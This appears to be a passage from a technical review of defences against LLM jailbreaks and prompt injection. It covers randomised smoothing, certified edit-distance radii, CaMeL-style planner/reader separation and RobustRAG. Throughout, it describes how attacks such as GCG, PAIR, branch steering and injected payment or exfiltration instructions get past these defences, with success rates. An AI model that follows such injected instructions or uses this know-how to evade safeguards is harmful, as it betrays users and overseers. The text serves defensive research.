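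Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM does not provide because it samples random characters and takes a vote. They therefore ran GCG on a substitute that adds noise to the suffix's tokens instead of the prompt's characters, then tested the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

This is weak evidence of robustness because the substitute averages the target answer's log-probability over the noisy copies, and a similar average had already proved ineffective for attacking smoothed image classifiers. Also, attacks such as PAIR and random search don't need gradients.

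### What the noise does to ordinary answers

SmoothLLM also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, 5% patch noise and 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%, and swap noise lowered it to 64.3%. On OpenBookQA, a four-choice science test, accuracy fell from 33.8% to about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The paper describes the scores with and without the defence as particularly close on OpenBookQA and on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text. But Llama 2 scored only 51.6% on ToxiGen without any noise, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

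The paper proposes a variant that uses the vote only to decide whether to answer, and then answers the original prompt. This restored accuracy on an instruction-following test. As printed, though, the rule returns the answer to the original prompt unless every noisy copy is jailbroken. When the noise defeats an attack, the rule would send the unaltered attack to the base model and return the result, so a developer who implemented it literally would have almost no defence. The description is probably wrong, because this rule can't have produced the attack success rates reported for the variant, such as 0% for GCG on Vicuna.

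In the abstract of the paper's 2025 journal version, Robey and colleagues dropped the claim that SmoothLLM sets the state of the art and wrote only that it "offers improved robustness".

### Prompts that survive the noise

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, tested SmoothLLM with 10 copies and 10% swap noise. All four creators of SmoothLLM were among the co-authors. They took prompts that had been made to break the undefended models and reused them against the defended ones:

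| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SmoothLLM | GPT-4, no defence | GPT-4, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 34% | 19% |
| Popular hand-written template | 90% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written prompt plus random search | 89% | 68% | 78% | 56% |

Nobody designed these prompts to survive noise. The original paper reported near-zero success for the random-search attack, and JailbreakBench also found low rates on Llama 2 (0%) and GPT-3.5 (4%), so the result depends heavily on the model. Chao and colleagues point out that reused attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

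Later attacks confirmed this even on Llama 2, where SmoothLLM had looked strongest. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of at least 80% against all three kinds of noise, using an attack selected to survive them. *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found that inserted characters weakened its attack on Llama 2 but that swap noise made it succeed more often, and a manual check confirmed that most of the answers were harmful. *CCJA* (2025) found that SmoothLLM stops GCG but struggles with prompts that read as coherent text.

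In terms of the formula, these attacks have a low α, and the vote then works for the attacker.

### Fragility that fades instead of switching off

A k-unstable attack works perfectly up to k − 1 changes and never works after that. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how attacks really behave as more characters change. They ran GCG and PAIR on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that success falls off gradually:

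attack success rate after i changes ≈ a × e^(−bi) + c.

One explanation is that an attack depends on a few critical characters, and each random change has the same chance of hitting one. For GCG on Llama 2 with swap noise, the fit gives b = 0.376, which corresponds to a 31% chance per change. The constant c is a floor that more noise doesn't lower. It was 1.3% in this fit and 4.3% in a fit for patch noise. PAIR generally had a higher floor and a slower decline.

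Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the original assumption overly conservative. They are right below k changes, where it counts attacks as successful even if the noise has already broken them. Above k changes, the assumption is too optimistic because it treats a small chance of success as zero.

They replace it with a (k, ε)-unstable condition: when the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. This gives

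α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[the noise hits at least k characters of the suffix].

In the SmoothLLM paper's worked example, a company wants Llama 2 to stop GCG attacks at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 5%. The fitted curve for swap noise falls below 5% at 5.5 changes, so k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the noise changes 24. At least six of those changes fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. The paper recommends 10 copies, which by the exact formula would stop 99.998% of attacks. Two copies would stop 99.5%.

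### Why ε doesn't carry over to the next attack

The data don't support the 99.998% figure, because ε is defined for a single suffix, while the fitted curve averages over the suffixes for many different requests. Suppose the average success rate is 5% when every noisy copy has at least six changes. If every suffix has a 5% chance of succeeding on each noisy copy, about 3 attacks in a million get past a vote of ten. If instead one suffix in 20 always survives the noise and the others never do, the measured curve would look the same, but about 5% of the suffixes would get past the vote every time, roughly 18,000 times as many attacks.

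An attacker would also keep the suffix that works and reuse it. For that suffix ε is 100%, whatever the average was.

The floor in the fitted curves may well come from such a mixture, but this can't be determined from the published averages. A tester would have to test each suffix under noise many times and report how the success rates vary across suffixes. Even then, the result would describe only the suffixes that GCG produces when it attacks an undefended model. A search that scores each suffix by how often it still works under noise would produce a distribution with a higher ε.

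Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude part of this problem by assuming that the attacker can't see the random seeds or adjust the suffix in response to the noisy copies within one run of the defence. This is normally true of real attackers, but they can still submit a prompt, read the answer, revise the prompt and try again. An ε fitted to non-adaptive attacks gives no information about the prompts they will find this way.

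### Noise that rewrites the prompt

Character noise does little against many readable attacks, so *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which votes over rewritten copies of the prompt, such as paraphrases, summaries or translations. A small trained network can choose the type of rewrite for each prompt. The paper reports that SemanticSmooth had the best trade-off between safety and usefulness among the defences it compared, on three models and three attacks.

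In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combine noise with rewriting. They damage each copy of the prompt with character or word noise, then repair it with one of seven kinds of rewrite. The base model answers the repaired copies, and a judge counts acceptances and refusals. The system answers the original prompt if most copies are accepted, and otherwise returns one of the refusals.

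The "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about the vote. To stop an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the allowed failure rate of the whole defence, the theorem requires

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For 10 copies and a 95% success rate, the paper's bound requires an α of at least 88.7%. That value is sufficient but far from necessary, although the paper calls the bound tight and describes it as a requirement. By the exact binomial formula, an α of about 70% is enough, and at 88.7% the defence would succeed 99.97% of the time. With fewer than six copies, the bound requires an α above 100%, which is impossible. Yet the paper's experiment with two copies stopped at least 99% of GCG attacks on Llama 2.

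The more important limit is that the theorem takes α as given. It shows that voting works if one noisy copy already stops the attack most of the time, which is the amplification in the table above. To link α to the amount of noise, Lin and colleagues assume that α rises by at least a fixed amount, L, for each unit of noise. They call L a Lipschitz constant, although that term normally means an upper bound on how fast a function changes, and L is a lower bound. An attack that noise barely affects has an L close to zero, and the required noise can then exceed 100% of the prompt.

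The experiments are more informative than the theorem. In the adaptive test, PAIR queried the defended model and revised its prompts based on the model's answers. The table shows results on Vicuna, and the two methods that have a trained rewrite selector use it. The last column shows accuracy on a test of following ordinary instructions.

| Defence | PAIR prompts made for the undefended model | Adaptive PAIR | Instruction accuracy |
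|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 22% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20% | 22% | 36.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 19.3% |

Adaptive PAIR also got past SmoothLLM on 40% of requests to GPT-3.5, 28% to Qwen2.5 and 8% to Llama 2. SmoothLLM roughly halved instruction accuracy on all three open models. Smoothing by rewriting preserved most of that accuracy and stopped more attacks, so it was the better kind of smoothing on these tests. Erase-and-check stopped the most PAIR attacks on Vicuna but damaged ordinary answers as much as SmoothLLM did.

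The differences between the two rewriting methods are small. All the PAIR rates are even percentages, which is consistent with 50 requests per test. If each test used 50 requests, 22% and 28% are 11 and 14 successes, too close to rank the methods. The adaptive test is also weak, because PAIR was designed in 2023 for undefended models, and letting it query a defended one doesn't give it a strategy for beating the vote. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

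Another experiment in the paper shows that the more effective type of noise depends on the attack. Without any repair, character changes alone cut GCG's success rate from 95% to between 3% and 10%, but PAIR's only from 98% to between 72% and 78%. Word changes left GCG with a higher success rate (17% to 26%) and PAIR with a lower one (50% to 60%) than character changes did. The defender must choose the mixture of changes before seeing the attack, and the attacker can then choose the attack the mixture handles worst.

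### Whether raising the cost is enough

Robey and colleagues defend smoothing partly on its efficiency. A standard GCG run takes about 256,000 queries and at least 90 minutes to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM defends a prompt in about four seconds with ten queries. It needs no retraining and works with models available to the defender only through a commercial interface. Even if it can't stop a determined attacker, a defence that makes copied suffixes useless forces attackers to use a harder method.

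Smoothing should also help against attacks that succeed by luck. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful Best-of-N text prompts, the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time. If every such prompt had a 30% chance of working on each of ten copies, it would work on a majority of them less than 5% of the time.

The defender's advantage in number of queries is smaller than it seems. The paper puts it at five to six orders of magnitude, but 256,000 queries for the attacker against ten for the defender is a difference of a little over four. More importantly, the attacker only has to find a suffix once, while the defender makes nine extra queries for every prompt from every user. Those extra queries outnumber the attacker's after about 28,000 prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Running the copies in parallel adds little delay, but anyone who pays by the token pays about ten times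 as much.

The defender is even worse off against readable attacks. PAIR needed only about 24 queries per success against undefended GPT-4. If smoothing halves PAIR's success rate, the attacker needs about twice as many queries, while the defender uses ten times as much compute to answer each one.

The brittle attacks that smoothing stops best have also become less useful to attackers. In 2026 tests by Hofer and colleagues, GCG suffixes optimised on open models worked less than 1% of the time on GPT-5, even without smoothing. A developer might still add a vote to a small open model that is vulnerable to these suffixes, as an extra layer that takes little compute. For a newer model, the developer would need evidence from tests against readable, adaptive attacks, where the published results for smoothing are weakest.

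## Why edit distance is a poor measure of a prompt attack

Certificates for images and edited text cover changes up to a certain size, measured from an original input. Someone attacking an image classifier usually starts with one, such as a photograph of a road sign, and has to keep the changes small enough that people still see the same sign. A jailbreaker only has to fool the model. As Kumar and colleagues point out, such a user doesn't need to hide the changes, and people can easily spot the suffixes that GCG produces. An attacker who injects a prompt may want to hide it from the user, but white text on a white page can hide a long prompt as easily as a short one.

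### Choosing a centre

A text certificate covers every text within a certain number of edits of one starting text. Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who edits a benign input until the model gives a harmful answer. Their tests, however, certify refusals of harmful requests, so the certificates cover edits to those requests rather than edits to a benign input.

Suppose a model refuses a plain request for a phishing email, and the certified radius around that request is two tokens. The model will also refuse every version with one or two tokens replaced, so an attacker can't succeed within that limit by misspelling a word or swapping in a synonym. But the certificate doesn't cover a request for the same email as part of a scene in a novel, because that request shares few tokens with the original.

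A certificate centred on a harmless prompt that the model answers rules out attacks that make the model refuse it. Kumar and colleagues don't certify this case because users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. A third party might have a reason, such as getting a filter to block a web page for every reader by planting text in it. This certificate doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because it only guarantees that the model keeps answering.

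If the smoothed model accepts a prompt with a certified radius of two, the defender learns only that the prompt isn't a refused request with one or two tokens changed. A jailbreak written from scratch can pass that check as easily as an ordinary prompt.

Prompt injection often has an original text, the web page or email before the attacker added to it. The natural centre for a guarantee is the user's request together with the clean page, and the guarantee should be that the model acts the same way with the attacker's text added. Erase-and-check can't provide this, because it works by deleting the attacker's text to uncover a harmful request, and deleting an injection uncovers a harmless page. If the attacker wrote the whole page, there is no clean version to use as a centre.

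### A few tokens against a few hundred

The certified radii are also much shorter than most attacks. For their main set-up, in which the attacker may replace tokens anywhere, Chen and colleagues report a best average radius of about two tokens, while a typical GCG suffix has 20. Even a two-token radius requires a very low detection threshold. Averaged over three detectors given partly masked prompts, the radius was 1.64 tokens at the paper's threshold of 0.0046%, 0.89 at 1%, and zero at 10%.

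Longer prompts have larger radii, but the radii are still small relative to the prompt. Chen and colleagues repeated each harmful request up to five times, which produced texts of up to roughly 80 tokens. When they masked a quarter of the tokens, the average radius rose from 1.44 to 6.84 tokens, still less than a tenth of the longest text. When they masked a tenth of the tokens, the average radius levelled off just below four.

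Many jailbreaks are much longer than 20 tokens. One example in *Breaking the Assumptions*, a story with a cast of expert characters, runs to more than 200 words even when abridged. The paper calls a jailbreak semantic if it reads as ordinary language and has no compact part whose removal would disarm it. In a test of erase-and-check on 100 public jailbreaks, the average success rate over six models was 13.16% whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, compared with 13.33% without a defence. This is consistent with the jailbreaks having no compact part to remove, but the measurements are rough. On one model the recorded success rate rose from 0% to 11% with the defence in place, although a filter that only blocks prompts can't cause harmful answers.

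An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, each of which may be a harmless question with no edits. Four of the six models refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks. In four-turn conversations, attackers broke the same four models between 5% and 76% of the time, even with a monitor reading the conversation so far.

An attacker can inject text of any length. Suppose 500 of a page's 5,000 tokens are the attacker's, and the defender wants to certify a majority vote over randomly ablated copies of the page. More than half of the copies must contain none of the attacker's tokens. Each token kept in a copy has about a 90% chance of being clean, and 0.9⁷ is less than one half, so each copy could keep at most six tokens.

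### When the answer should change

A larger certified radius is not always better, because changing one word can change whether a model should answer. "How do I kill a process?" is about stopping a computer program and deserves an answer, but it differs by only one word from "How do I kill a person?" If a model's decision to answer or refuse either question has a certified radius of one word, the model must answer both or refuse both.

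More generally, suppose two requests of equal length differ in D tokens and need different responses. If a model responds correctly to both, with certified radii r₁ and r₂, then

r₁ + r₂ < D.

Otherwise both certificates would cover some text between the two requests, and the model would have to give that text two different responses. For the two questions about killing, D is 1, so both radii must be zero.

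Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this problem in image classifiers. They distinguish two kinds of error that a small change can cause:

- In a sensitivity error, the correct answer stays the same but the model's answer changes.
- In an invariance error, the correct answer changes but the model's answer stays the same.

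A certificate rules out sensitivity errors within its radius, but it guarantees an invariance error wherever the correct answer changes within that radius.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct answer than to any input with a different one. Edit distance is not aligned. A model should refuse both "How do I kill a person?" and "What is the best way to murder someone?", which share no words, but it should answer "How do I kill a process?", which differs from the first question by only one word.

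Let ε* be the distance from an input x to the nearest input with a different correct answer. If the distance is misaligned at x, some input with the same correct answer as x is at least ε* away. The trade-off then depends on the certified radius r:

- If r < ε*, the certificate doesn't cover that input, so a sensitivity error remains possible.
- If r ≥ ε*, the certificate covers the nearest input with a different correct answer, so the model is certain to get that one wrong.

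Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the second case on a classifier of handwritten digits. A proof guaranteed that the classifier would label at least 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 digits automatically and 50 by hand to look like other digits, staying within this limit. They then asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and unaltered images. The classifier agreed with the people on 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but people no longer saw the original digit in many of the images it covered.

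Classifiers trained or designed to resist small changes did worse on these images than an undefended one. On the automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers, the undefended classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, while five robust classifiers did so between 8% and 27% of the time.

Chen and colleagues estimated how large a correct radius could be for harmful requests. For each of 50 requests, they marked the smallest set of tokens whose loss would remove the harmful meaning. If that set has K tokens, a perfect judge would change its verdict after the right K edits, so the largest correct radius is K − 1. The average of K − 1 was 2.12 tokens, and their detector based on GPT-4o already reached 2.02. Better mathematics could therefore add very little to the radius for short requests without making the detector wrong. Repeating the requests five times raised the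 estimated limit to 14.6 tokens, and the certificates fell well short of that.

Another of Chen and colleagues' detectors, based on Llama 3 8B, exceeded the limit of 2.12 tokens when GPT-4o filled in the masked words before the check. Its average radius was then 2.76 tokens, compared with 1.82 in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from the surrounding words. If their annotations are right, this certificate covers some texts that no longer contain a harmful request. However, they marked the tokens themselves, without independent annotators, so the limit is only an estimate.

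Added text can also change whether a prompt is harmful. Chen and colleagues give the example of a harmful request followed by an instruction not to answer it. The instruction is only four tokens long, but it arguably makes the whole prompt harmless. Erase-and-check deletes the instruction, finds the harmful request and flags the prompt.

A defender may reasonably accept such errors when a certificate is centred on a harmful request, since refusing a harmless question is usually less serious than answering a dangerous one. This reasoning doesn't apply when the certificate is centred on a harmless request, because an invariance error then means that the model answers a request it should refuse.

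### Measuring distance by meaning

A distance based on meaning could replace token counts, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as solving the original classification task. With such a distance for prompts, a defender would need only one harmful and one harmless example. Any new prompt would be closer to the example of its own kind, so comparing the two distances would give the defender a perfect filter.

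The result concerns perfect alignment, so an imperfect distance may still be useful. One candidate is the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. A defender could add Gaussian noise to a prompt's embedding and have the base model classify the noisy embedding. Cohen and colleagues' theorem would then guarantee the same answer for every text whose embedding lies within the certified radius.

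That guarantee holds for any embedding, including one that puts a harmful request right next to a harmless one. Because a network computes the distance, an attacker can search for the network's mistakes, such as a rewording that keeps the harmful meaning but has an embedding outside the radius. The proof can't rule this out because it makes no assumption about meaning.

Researchers have started to study robustness in embedding and representation spaces. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* cites earlier work that smooths models for images and text, treating the text as embeddings. It also describes Knowledge Continuity, a 2024 method based on how smoothly a model's behaviour varies with its internal representations. This method gives probabilistic guarantees rather than a worst-case certificate for every attack up to a stated size.

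*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses language models to decide what counts as the same meaning when testing guard models, which estimate whether another model's answer is safe. One language model paraphrases each answer, and another discards paraphrases that it judges to have changed the meaning. The guard model should give all the remaining versions the same score. The paper uses these paraphrases both to test the guard model and to train it for consistency. This can expose sensitivity to wording that edit distance would miss. But the test covers only paraphrases that the first model wrote and the second accepted, so it provides an estimate rather than a worst-case guarantee.

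Defences that paraphrase a prompt before voting have a similar difficulty. *Breaking the Assumptions* notes that SemanticSmooth, the best-known of them, makes no formal claim. To certify such a vote by the overlap argument, a defender would need to know how often two prompts lead to the same paraphrase. For masking, the defender can work this out by counting positions. For a neural paraphraser, the defender could estimate the overlap for one pair of prompts, but a certificate needs a lower bound on the overlap for every prompt the attacker might write. Even a perfect paraphraser, which treated all prompts with the same meaning identically, would only make the model respond consistently to that meaning. If the model answers a harmful request when it appears in a story, it would also answer the request in every paraphrase of that story.

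### Limiting the length and place of untrusted text

An application can instead restrict which part of the prompt an attacker may write. It can enforce this limit exactly and measure the attack by counting tokens, which makes a proof possible. But the limit rules out little in a jailbreak, where the whole request is untrusted.

The limit is more useful when the application can identify which passage came from outside. If the defender masks each token in that passage independently with probability β, all d tokens are masked with probability β^d. Even if all the masked copies produce the same answer, this probability must exceed one half to certify the majority vote against any text in the passage. The defender must therefore mask about 97% of a 20-token passage on average, and about 99.7% of a 200-token passage.

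Chen and colleagues' suffix experiment shows the same pattern at their much lower threshold. They masked tokens only after the first ten of each request, including in padding added at the end. The average certified radius was 3.87 tokens with 10% masking, 6.57 with 25% and 12.35 with 50%. Even at this threshold, certifying 20 changed tokens would take about 61% masking. With everything after the first ten tokens masked, the radius was unlimited, because the detector no longer read anything the attacker could change. An application that summarises web pages can't get its guarantee this way, because its model has to read the pages.

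## Guarantees that do not depend on noise

An application whose model reads untrusted text can still limit what that text affects. Suppose a model reads a web page, and ordinary software accepts only a whole number from 1 to 10 as its answer. Whoever wrote the page may be able to choose the number, but nothing on the page can make the system send an email. This worst-case guarantee covers every possible string of any length, even if the model follows every injected instruction, and it requires neither noise nor a measure of edit distance.

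*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

### One email and one payment

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies this principle to agents that use tools. It develops a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a plumber's latest email and pay the bill:

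1. The planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the reading model for the account number and the amount, and calls the tool that sends money.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return values.
3. The interpreter labels both values as untrusted because they came from an email. Anything the program computes from them gets the same label.
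4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the rule for that tool.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built an agent with a subset of CaMeL's rules. Its rule for sending money rejects any payment whose details carry the untrusted label.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send $1,000 to a stranger. The planning model never receives the instruction, so it can't add a second payment to the program. The reading model may follow the instruction and return the stranger's account number, but the rule blocks the payment. The rule would also block payment of the plumber's real bill, because it depends only on where the details came from. To get the bill paid, the user would have to supply the account number and the amount.

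Let u be the user's request, e the email, and P the set of tool calls that the program and the rules allow. If F(u, e) is the probability that the system makes a call outside P, the guarantee is

maxₑ F(u, e) = 0,

where the maximum is over every possible email. This is the worst-case formula with a narrower definition of failure, since fooling the reading model doesn't count unless a forbidden action follows.

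A second label can protect secrets. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a similar system, FIDES, that labels data as secret or public as well as trusted or untrusted. *Flowsh* (2026) applies such labels to a command shell for agents and lets data leave only if every recipient has permission to read it.

### What the attacker can still change

The set P can include harmful calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan fixes the recipient, but an injection in a calendar entry can still change the message.

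An attacker can also influence which part of the plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it writes a long program with a branch for each situation that might arise, such as a website showing a cookie notice. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed its plan, clicked on the notice and landed on the attacker's site. The researchers also tried two checks on the reading model's reports, but versions of their attacks got past both.

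### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo with CaMeL's rules on and off. The table also includes their own agent, Randori, which lets the planning model exempt particular values from a rule before the system reads any untrusted data.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
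| CaMeL, rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

Separating planning from reading stopped nearly all the attacks even without rules. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. The rules stopped the few remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. There were only 16 different tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the 37.5% figure is about 11% to 64%.

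*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) compared ten defences under an adaptive attack whose only feedback was whether its injections worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models.

Better models may reduce part of this loss in task completion. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without rules on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points on the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. A stronger model can anticipate more of what the data might contain, but it still can't complete a task that a rule forbids.

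The defence reduces performance more for agents that operate a screen. Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, and it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt per task, the figure was 28%.

### Errors in the rules and the code

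Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Rules about where data came from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one, so they must block both or allow both. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, which CaMeL's creators consider outside its scope.

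A user's request can also remove the protection of a fixed plan. When a task told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. With the rules off, an injection in the file succeeded. Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests were the most vulnerable in general. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and at most 64% otherwise.

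Even when the rules are right, the interpreter has to track labels correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss information that a program reveals by *not* doing something. Suppose a program sets a public variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an email only if "rich" is true, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. The planning model writes the program, so an attacker can't write it directly, but a guarantee for every program has to cover it.

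The researchers also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make it count as trusted. They wrote their own interpreter and verified with a proof checker that it doesn't have this kind of flaw. Under their theorem, changing the untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of the protected results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Exemptions like Randori's weaken the guarantee for trust but not the one for secrecy.

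Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar problem when several agents work together. They gave one agent access to a database of job applicants, let another send messages, and had a third coordinate them. All three ran CaMeL, without rules. The user asked for a Slack message to a colleague summarizing the applicants, but the database contained an injection. The coordinating agent copied the injected text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the text as an instruction from its user, and the agent emailed the data to the attacker.

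They prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, some request will break the guarantee in any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data. They propose passing instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the proposed separation. However, these were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence.

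The rules may have gaps. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL checks each tool call separately. A rule that caps a single payment at $100 would therefore allow twenty payments of $99. *SPA* (2026) notes that when developers write a rule for each tool, the guarantee depends on every rule being correct and complete.

### Counting bad documents

CaMeL doesn't stop an attacker from changing the content of a summary. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), provides some protection for the content of answers based on several documents. A search assistant usually puts all the documents it finds into one prompt, where a single bad one can change the whole answer. RobustRAG instead has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers.

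For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves k documents, and the attacker gets k′ bad ones onto the list, pushing out the k′ lowest-ranked. The remaining k − k′ clean documents produce the same votes as before, because the model reads each one alone. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the answer stays the same if, among the clean documents,

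winner's votes − runner-up's votes > k′.

With one bad document in ten, a vote of 6 to 3 among the clean ones is enough, whatever the bad one contains.

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG can count keywords instead. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least μ of the separate answers, then asks the model to answer the question from those keywords alone. The bad documents can add at most k′ to any keyword's count. A keyword is therefore always kept if it appears in at least μ clean answers, and never kept if it appears in fewer than μ − k′. The attacker can only decide whether the keywords in between are kept. To certify an answer, the researchers try every combination of those keywords and take the worst result.

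With one bad document in ten, the certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on questions with short answers. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 78% to 81% of the multiple-choice questions and 53% to 71% of the short-answer questions correctly. The certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten documents were bad. On the short-answer questions, RobustRAG cut the success rate of a prompt injection attack from 66–97% to 5–15%. The proof applies to any model, but these percentages are specific to the two models tested, which date from 2023.

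This guarantee is worst-case over the bad documents and average-case over the questions, just as erase-and-check's guarantee is average-case over harmful requests. The researchers calculate it from clean documents and known correct answers, so it measures in advance how reliable the system is and doesn't certify the particular answer a user receives.

RobustRAG resembles token ablation but works on whole documents. Ablation makes many copies of a page, each keeping a random subset of its tokens, and the attacker's tokens can appear in most of them. In RobustRAG, the model reads one document at a time, so a bad document of any length affects only one vote.

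The defender controls the noise in randomised smoothing, but the attacker largely determines how many bad documents reach the model. Xiang and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a small number for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. But someone who gets six pages into the top ten violates this assumption without needing a better prompt. The method also can't protect an assistant that reads a single email, because there are no other documents to outvote the email. Questions that require facts from several documents remain an open problem.

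### When the user is the attacker

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) assumes, as CaMeL and FIDES do, that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are all trusted. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so a request for weapon instructions disguised as a story is labeled as trusted. The answer is only text, so there may be no tool call for a rule to check. RobustRAG doesn't help either, because it protects answers from bad documents, whether or not the question is harmful.

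A developer can rule out jailbreaks by restricting what the model can output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as giving the customer a link to their last order. If the model can't add text of its own, no prompt can get weapon instructions out of it, but it also can't answer questions its developer didn't anticipate.

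### Whether anyone can prevent prompt injection

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which discusses the security of its browser agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

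These statements don't contradict CaMeL's guarantee, which holds even if the model reading the text obeys the attacker. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and cites CaMeL's paper as one of the first major publications on this approach. David C endorses the simple rule that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that reads email from strangers would have no access to a payment tool. David C also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.
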